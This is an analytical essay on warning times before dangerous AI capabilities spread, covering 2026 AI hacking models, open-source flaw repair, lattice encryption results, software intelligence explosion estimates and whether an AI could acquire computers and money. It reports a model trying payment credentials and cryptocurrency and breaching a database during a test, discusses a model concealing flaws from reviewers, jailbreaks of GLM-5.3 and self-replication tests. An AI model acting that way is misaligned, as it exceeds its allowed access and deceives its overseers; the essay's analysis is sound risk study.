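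Others think the proposals are too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland doubts that companies will know how to do so within a year or two. He estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in one country would not be enough. If China refused any agreement, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

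## Did the warnings of 2026 leave enough time?

Two warnings in 2026 provide real dates for the inequality. In April, Anthropic announced that a new model was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected defenders. At the end of November, Anthropic published an attack that one of its models had found on some of the mathematics behind new encryption methods. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to replace older encryption faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries.

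### The head start for defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a programme of the same name that let organisations search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks, so they were warned before the public. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic paid for their use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

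By then the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had repaired both by the day of the announcement, but 99% of the flaws still needed attention, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. Anthropic had not trained it for security work, so anyone watching only for training in hacking would not have anticipated the skill.

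Anthropic never expected the head start to be long enough to finish defending the world's computer systems. It wrote in April that this work might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within a few months. In June, Anthropic's Jason Clinton forecast that open-weight models would have the ability in seven to ten months, and that about 18 hard months would follow. In July, AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind in hacking, which suggested they would catch up somewhat sooner than Clinton had forecast.

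### Finding flaws faster than people could repair them

Anthropic reported in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

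These companies could repair their own code. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs to those projects went much more slowly.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
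| High or critical flaws reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired, out of those reported | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Some of the 530 had been reported without a human check, because the maintainers preferred that. If the flaws that nobody had checked were serious as often as the checked ones, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total, and the 75 repairs would be about 2% of them.

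The count of repairs was low partly because it was made early. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder makes it public, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that average probably leaves out flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

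If Anthropic sent all 530 reports after 7 April, it was reporting roughly 12 serious flaws a day. At that pace, it would have told maintainers of roughly 1,700 of the 3,900 flaws by the end of August, and reporting alone would have taken until around March 2027.

Users then have to install each repair. If making the repair takes two weeks and installing it takes the 55 days in Verizon's figures, a maintainer had to receive a report by about the third week of June for half of the affected organisations to be safe at the end of August. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it planned to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to reporting them, repairing them and getting the repairs installed. That was the right priority, and it may have raised the pace considerably.

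Companies that searched their own code could repair flaws much more easily, because they did not have to find a volunteer, persuade them that the flaw was real and wait for a fix. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### When open-weight models caught up

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. These two skills spread at different times. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits, since earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this is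 only partial evidence. But in June, two security companies found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in tests of finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). For finding flaws, defenders had at most about two months between Anthropic's announcement and an open-weight equivalent.

The ability to exploit flaws took longer to spread. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The weights were available by about the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

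Whether Mythos Preview's ability became widespread on that date depends on the test. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes trials in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well below the 78% scored by Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's slightly stronger successor (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

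In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar skills had "now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had separately found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

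The lag was probably under five months for building individual exploits. For the strongest hacking ability as a whole, it was probably more than six months, since GLM-5.3 was still below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Clinton's estimate of seven to ten months was too long for exploits, whether he was counting from April or June, but it may prove right for complete attacks on a network. If the 18 hard months began when GLM-5.3's weights came out, they will last until about the end of February 2028.

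On 6 October, Anthropic also replaced its limited release with three levels of access, through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking work. By then, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about five weeks.

### Black October

The weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 were fairly quiet, and as of 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Disclosures then surged. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) listed eight problems from about one week, in software ranging from code libraries to databases. In one, somebody posted details of Linux flaws to the wrong group chat. By 27 October, the wave of disclosures and attacks had the nickname "Black October" (The Daily Dot, *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*, 2026).

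PHP2Shell, the best known of these problems, was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's server and had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. News of them leaked before fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), so defenders lost the private repair period that the 90-day convention is supposed to give them.

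A group with suspected links to China used these flaws to take complete control of 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government. AI helped carry out the attack (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Attackers also used the flaws to reach scrambled passwords and the secret codes behind two-step logins at a European government body, and left signs that they had used AI agents (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

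Another flaw, in the code-management software GitLab, received the maximum severity rating of 10. It affected versions going back twelve years that organisations run on their own servers (The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026)). GitLab released a fix, but each organisation had to install it. Alpine Linux, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, upgraded GitLab but was still exposed because the flaw was in a separate component, the programming language Ruby. The project discovered this after an attempted break-in and then rebuilt the server (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)). A survey of which organisations had installed the GitLab upgrade would have wrongly counted Alpine as safe.

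A break-in at two government-related networks is real harm, but the number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, even if attackers do nothing. At the 21 large organisations that Epoch AI examined, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, mostly while defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers did not. But attackers can learn from each disclosure where to look, as Epoch AI's experiment with the Firefox fixes showed. More disclosures therefore make people safer if they update quickly, but may put those who update slowly in more danger.

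It is also hard to say how much the spread of AI contributed to the October attacks. Government hackers were breaking into networks long before AI could help them, and an attack that used an AI agent may not have needed one as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Nathan Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the April warnings were exaggerated. If the weights of Mythos had been released by accident, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". Attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. He added that those who feared a disaster had made a prediction that events could now prove wrong.

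At the end of the month, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) largely stood by the argument, though he was nervous about it. He expected that the software industry would have to adopt a new and expensive way of working, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for that. The Wall Street Journal had reported that cyberattack responders were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. He gave less weight to a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because thefts from that industry were common long before these models.

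Lambert also distinguished between finding an exploit and using it to harm someone. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 built a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site before they updated their browsers. This is a fair reason to expect less harm than a list of flaws suggests, although getting people to click on links is one of the easier parts of an attack.

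The evidence through October fits Lambert's "acceleration" better than a disaster, but it does not support the claim about April. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been searching for and fixing flaws for almost five months, and the most widely used browsers and operating systems had benefited first. Because defenders had this head start, nobody can tell from a quiet September whether the danger was small or Project Glasswing had removed much of it. One month was also a short time to wait for evidence, since break-ins can go unnoticed for much longer, as one by Anthropic's own models did.

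For hacking, the warning left enough time for large companies to repair many of the flaws in their own products, but not for volunteers to work through the open-source flaws or for every organisation that runs its own servers to install the repairs.

### Encryption and the long replacement

In the encryption case, the first warning came much earlier. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used kinds of encryption, so NIST began looking for replacements in 2016. Most of the methods it chose rely on problems that are very hard to solve in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit those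 patterns.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that an internal Claude model had found. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, explained in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice encryption. A program had checked the proofs.

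The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but far more slowly than it would if every increase of one in n doubled it. For n = 1,000, a method that takes n³ steps needs a billion. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which is hopeless. A typical quasi-polynomial method, with n raised to the power log₂n, needs about 10³⁰. That is still far too many to be practical, but cryptographers had hoped for something much closer to the hopeless case. (These are illustrations of the growth rates, not estimates for this attack.)

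Reviewers responded within days. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on a secret key, or ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

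For the public, detection and spread of this attack happened on the same day, because anyone could read the papers on 30 November. Publishing the attack was acceptable because it does not work against the standards in use and needs a powerful quantum computer. Cryptographers could therefore look for improvements to it before criminals had any use for them. Publishing a flaw in PHP the same way would be reckless, because criminals could exploit it right away.

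The separate discoveries about encryption already in use are harder to judge because nobody has published them. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed they were unrelated to the lattice papers. US officials urged a faster switch but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Secrecy keeps the details from attackers, though they can infer from the warning that there is something to find. But companies must then decide whether to spend a great deal of money on a warning they cannot check, which could lengthen the belief delay.

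Nobody can say when a secret discovery will spread. If outsiders found the same weakness ten months later, which is about the longest of the usual lags for open-weight models, they would have it at the end of September 2027. Federal agencies, which are planning for 2035, would have less than a tenth of the time they expected. They could protect their most important systems first but could not replace the encryption in every satellite, cash machine and medical device in ten months.

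Some of the harm can also begin before the encryption fails, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking them becomes available. A patient's genetic data may need to stay private for fifty years, and switching to new encryption in 2035 would not protect copies stored in 2026. To protect such data, the switch has to be finished before an eavesdropper starts recording, and it may already be too late for that.

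The main reason for optimism is that work on this response had begun ten years before the warning came. Cryptographers had already designed and tested replacements, and many organisations had begun to install them, because of a forecast about quantum computers that was unrelated to AI. Officials could therefore ask people to hurry. If they had needed to request new methods in December 2026, and the work had taken as long as it did the first time, the standards would have arrived in August 2034. In Toner's terms, the adaptation buffer had started years before the ability existed.

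### Without a cooperative developer

Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos Preview could do and to restrict it. Another developer might have acted more like Z.ai, which also judged its model dangerous but delayed releasing the weights by only two weeks. If Z.ai had reached this level of hacking ability first, maintainers would have had about enough time to repair one average flaw, and most users would not have installed the repair before the weights came out. A government that kept such a model for its own spies would have given its targets no warning.

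These two cases are also a biased sample, since they are known only because somebody noticed an ability and told people about it. If another developer missed or concealed a dangerous ability in 2026, there is no public detection date to compare with the start of widespread use. The cases show that a warning can arrive early enough to be useful, but not how often it does.

Both cases also concern people who might misuse what an AI had found. Software repairs work well against that danger because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever the attacker is. Neither Mythos Preview nor the model that studied lattices tried to interfere with the response, and Project Glasswing depended on Mythos Preview's help. The security researchers who checked its work could only examine the flaws it reported, so they could catch false alarms but were poorly placed to notice omissions. A model that wanted to keep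 a way into important systems could have reported thousands of real flaws and left out a few. Defenders could search the same code again with another company's model, which would probably find some of the missing flaws, but without a complete list they couldn't confirm that it had found them all.

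## Could AI that speeds up AI research shorten the interval?

Hardware limits how many copies of an AI can run, but the limit depends on the algorithm. A cluster that runs a million copies of one model can run two million copies of another that does the same work with half the computation. An AI that found such improvements would raise the limit on its own copies, and the extra copies could look for the next improvement. None of this requires new factories, chips or power lines, so people watching for the conspicuous construction that Carrier expected would see only a data centre using its usual amount of electricity.

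Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. If progress then kept getting faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, where "software" covers algorithms, training data, scaffolds and anything else that improves AI without more computing power.

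Human researchers already improve software quickly. Forethought cites one estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, and another that the cost of running one had halved every 3.6 months. It settled on a halving time of about six months for both. At that rate, Hertling's AI would go from needing 10,000 computers to needing one in 6.6 years, without any progress in hardware. If AI made the research eight times as fast, this would take ten months.

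### Whether each improvement comes sooner than the last

A single jump in speed would shorten the interval, but an explosion requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the one before. Every gain in efficiency lets the same machines run more AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy gains first, so the next gain takes more work. Which effect is larger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

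In Hertling's example, an AI needs 500 days to test 1,000 ideas one after another on the only computers it has. If every round produces software that needs half as many computers, the same machines can run two tests at once in the second round and four in the third. The value of r determines how many tests each round needs.

| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 tests, 500 days | 1,414 tests, 354 days | 2,000 tests, 250 days |
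| 1 | 1,000 tests, 500 days | 2,000 tests, 500 days | 4,000 tests, 500 days |
| 0.5 | 1,000 tests, 500 days | 4,000 tests, 1,000 days | 16,000 tests, 2,000 days |

Each round has twice the capacity to run tests as the one before it. It needs 1.41 times as many tests when r is 2, and four times as many when r is 0.5. In general, a round takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

Hertling used the 500 days to rule out a leap within weeks, and this holds for the first round whatever the value of r. But a modern AI's first round would not take 500 days. Running one copy takes only a tiny fraction of the cluster that trained it, so the AI could run a great many tests at once from the first day.

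### An estimate of r

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started with a measurement of how fast the compute needed to train image-recognition systems fell as the number of researchers grew, then adjusted it five times.

| Consideration | r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Measured progress in training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
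| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Scaffolds and other improvements after training help too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Good ideas will be scarcer by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row comes directly from data, and those data are not about language models. Several of the adjustments are largely judgement. The third row, for example, multiplies r by 1.45 to account for improvements made after training. Without that factor, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

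The calculation also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in the early 2020s, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast.

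Finally, software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the AI in their scenario could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reached a practical limit. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They then estimate how much more efficiently than a human an AI could learn. For instance, it might gain another factor of three to ten because a human expert spends only part of life studying the relevant subject. They say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

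From these ranges they calculated a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. They put the chance of at least three years of progress in four months at about 40%. The scenario includes no pauses for people to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe.

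The initial jump in speed may matter more than whether r is above 1, which is the focus of most discussion of the explosion. In the full formula, researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and have to share computers, so the time per doubling changes far less between rounds than in the table based on Hertling's example. With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days and the fastest takes ten. Doublings then slow as software approaches its limit, and by the end of the year each takes more than a month. The year still contains about 24 doublings, or three years of ordinary AI progress by Davidson and Houlden's conversion. If r is 0.9 instead, doublings never get faster, but the year still contains about 17 of them, or a little over two years of progress.

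If r is below 1, there will therefore be no explosion, but events could still move twice as fast as officials expect for a year. To rule that out too, a critic would have to show that the first jump is small.

Such a year would also increase the number of copies that existing hardware can run. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, on fixed hardware, six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million that are much more capable and think four times as fast. If AI is also improving the software, the earlier estimate of a million copies per training cluster is only a starting figure.

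### Experiments need computers

A company could have 900 times as much research labour but no more computers for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's formula lets extra labour make up for the lack of extra computing power, because it multiplies the square root of one by the square root of the other. Researchers who think 30 times as fast therefore make progress 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast, and under the formula more labour would always increase the speed further.

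The formula may be wrong about that. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their calculation, they found that labour replaces computing power easily. When they accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with frontier models, they found that both are necessary. They had too little data to determine which version was right.

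AI researchers seem to think that a shortage of computing power would hurt their work but not cripple it. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computers. In a later OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These are answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody in either group has worked alongside hundreds of AI agents competing for the same machines.

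OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more ideas than computing power to test them. In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. Within a week, the computing power going to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Computing power would become scarcer if the number of researchers rose 900-fold.

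Training a new model also takes months, however quickly researchers come up with ideas. But better software can shorten training. If training becomes 16 times as efficient, a developer can repeat a 100-day run in about six days. It could instead train for 25 days and get a model that would previously have needed four times as much computation as the original run. Forethought considers this a plausible way around long training times, although the developer has to use some of each efficiency gain to train faster instead of to make the model more capable.

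Physical testing is harder to avoid. A program can check a proof or test code in seconds, but testing whether a new chip works or a drug is safe takes much longer. Runaway improvement in AI software could therefore make an AI far better at hacking within months, while its progress in biology or manufacturing would still be limited by the pace of work in laboratories and factories. That delay could give people more time to prepare for engineered viruses, but it would do little to protect a water company whose pumps run on software.

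Much of the progress attributed to algorithms may also have come from training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI can filter existing text or write new material, but it can't collect the world's web pages a second time. The finding may not apply to frontier models, because the largest models in the experiment were trained with about a hundred-millionth of the computation in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

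### AI doing AI research in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research "intern", an AI that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for each working day of their own.

The agents now need less human help, at least on the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, EconoTimes reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. But researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, and that would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Agents also succeeded far more often at monitoring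 training runs (79%) than at writing the code for running finished models (25%).

People still chose what to work on, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Anthropic measured something different, the share of its research and development in which Claude did most of a task after a broad instruction. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the measurement partly relied on Claude's own ratings.

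None of these figures measures how much faster research went. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code with Mythos Preview. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and progress strictly depends on the other half, useful output could at most double, even if coding took no time. The rest of the additional code would go toward ideas that previously didn't seem worth trying. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main obstacles.

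### Whether progress has already sped up

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November without most of its key evidence, found a clear acceleration. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on a broad index of ability at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Across all developers' models, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one.

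Another explanation is that Anthropic adopted reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount a year later, so the cause could have been the same. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it had seen internal evidence that outsiders have not.

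OpenAI's figures show a much sharper change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

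But the old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. On this account, part of the steep fall in loss comes from a backlog of research, and the fall should level off once OpenAI has used that up. In an explosion, the loss would keep falling fast or fall even faster.

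A lower loss also does not necessarily improve the finished model by the same amount. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The broader indices of ability had not broken from their trends as the loss had. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

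There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2026 and that AI contributed, but it does not show that r is above 1. Developers were also adding staff and computers, and progress can speed up for years on growing resources even if it would slow down on fixed ones. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that strength corresponds to r, r would be 0.1 to 0.2, below Davidson and Houlden's whole range. Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The figures published in November weaken that argument but do little to change his estimate of the loop's strength.

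Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. Davidson and Houlden cite two other sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Even a tenfold improvement could matter, because if the software needs only a tenth of the computation to run, the same machines can run ten times as many copies.

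### Two intervals that can move in opposite directions

Faster research at the leading companies could give people more time to prepare for misuse, because an ability would appear earlier at the frontier but would not necessarily reach attackers any earlier. But faster research shortens the time that matters for loss of control, which is how long it takes to get from an AI that people can manage to one that they can't.

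The earlier example of two developers on an ability index shows both effects. The leader starts 8 points ahead of the best open-weight developer and gains 24 points a year, while the open-weight developer gains 16. Suppose an AI 96 points above the leader's current one would be too capable for people to control.

| What speeds up | Leader's lead after a year | Time for open-weight models to close it | Time for the leader to gain 96 points |
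|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 points | 12 months | 4 years |
| The leader, twofold | 40 points | 30 months | 2 years |
| Both, twofold | 24 points | 9 months | 2 years |

If only the leader speeds up, the water plants have 30 months instead of 12 to make a repair that takes eight, but the people trying to keep the leader's AI under control have two years instead of four. If both developers speed up, the plants have only nine months for the repair, and the people working on control still have only two years.

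Whether AI systems that do research extend the leader's lead depends partly on computing power. If these systems can't do much without large experiments, a developer with little computing power will gain less from them, and the leader will pull ahead. If skilled reasoning can replace experiments, progress at the frontier will be faster, but smaller developers can join in too once they have good enough systems. They can buy some of that help from the leading companies, which sell access to their models. The lead also depends on secrecy. A new algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a competitor that learns it can save years of research without stealing any model weights.

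Faster progress also makes each delay in detection matter more. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's July models sixteen weeks later. At three times the recent pace, sixteen weeks would bring as much progress as almost a year does now, and at ten times, as much as three years. Officials could then have an accurate assessment of an older model but know little about the one the company is using.

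Legal thresholds would also become outdated sooner. European developers have to notify officials about models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, an ability that once took 10²⁶ calculations falls to that threshold after 27 months. If software improves eight times as fast, this takes a little over three months, and officials who rely on the threshold won't be notified of later models that reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Forethought therefore recommends that governments follow companies' research and test the models those companies use internally. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give testers some time between models, but they would have to be inside the company before the research sped up.

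## Could an AI obtain computers, money and help for itself?

Better software lets an AI run more copies on the computers it already has. An AI could also try to get more computers by renting them, breaking into them or persuading people to supply them. If it succeeded, it could run more copies without waiting for hardware to get cheaper.

Alexander Kruel argued on LessWrong in the early 2010s that obtaining computers, money and help would be much harder for an AI than it sounded. He compared an AI to 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know far more than the Romans, but they would run out of ammunition and could not make more. Kruel thought an AI would likewise need resources to acquire resources. The comparison is weaker for computers, because a modern AI runs on machines that companies rent out by the hour, whereas no one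 in Rome could supply machine guns.

### Renting computers

To run itself on a rented computer, an AI would need money, a copy of its own weights, and an account with a provider. The provider could close the account on suspicion.

A single machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough memory for a trillion-weight model. Renting it at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $210,000 a year, which a small business or a moderately successful criminal could afford. At the same price, the 290,000 chips in the earlier training cluster example would cost $7.6 billion a year, and a provider would scrutinize a customer who asked for that many.

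An AI might start with one machine and pay for the rest out of its earnings. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from around 2012, describes an AI that spends half its effort on improving its software and the other half on earning money for hardware. Suppose the copies of an AI running on one rented machine earn twice the rent every month, and the AI spends everything on renting more machines. It would have about 1,000 machines after ten months, with a rental bill of $215 million a year. But anyone else can rent the same machines and run similar models, and competition would push the price of the copies' work down towards the rent. To keep earning twice the rent, the AI would have to be much better than its competitors' models or steal, and stealing would give its victims a reason to look for it.

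To copy itself without help, an AI would have to obtain its weights, obtain computers, install itself on them and stay there. AISI tests models on simplified versions of these tasks, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

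AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. That would be enough for an AI that could keep trying, so the risk depends heavily on whether a failed attempt would be detected. The results also predate the 2026 models, which are much better at hacking. AISI had found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

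One of those newer models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get money during a hacking test that had been connected to the internet by mistake. It needed a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but could not pay for a number and eventually found a free email service. It later got into a security company's database. This is only one case, but it suggests that skill at hacking does not automatically bring money.

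### Taking over computers

Kruel expected people to notice an AI that was breaking into millions of computers, and to bomb it if necessary. He also thought the world's computer networks were too fragile and too poorly suited to running such an AI to be much use to it. Others replied that a few hundred computers might be enough, and that people could not disconnect them without knowing which ones they were.

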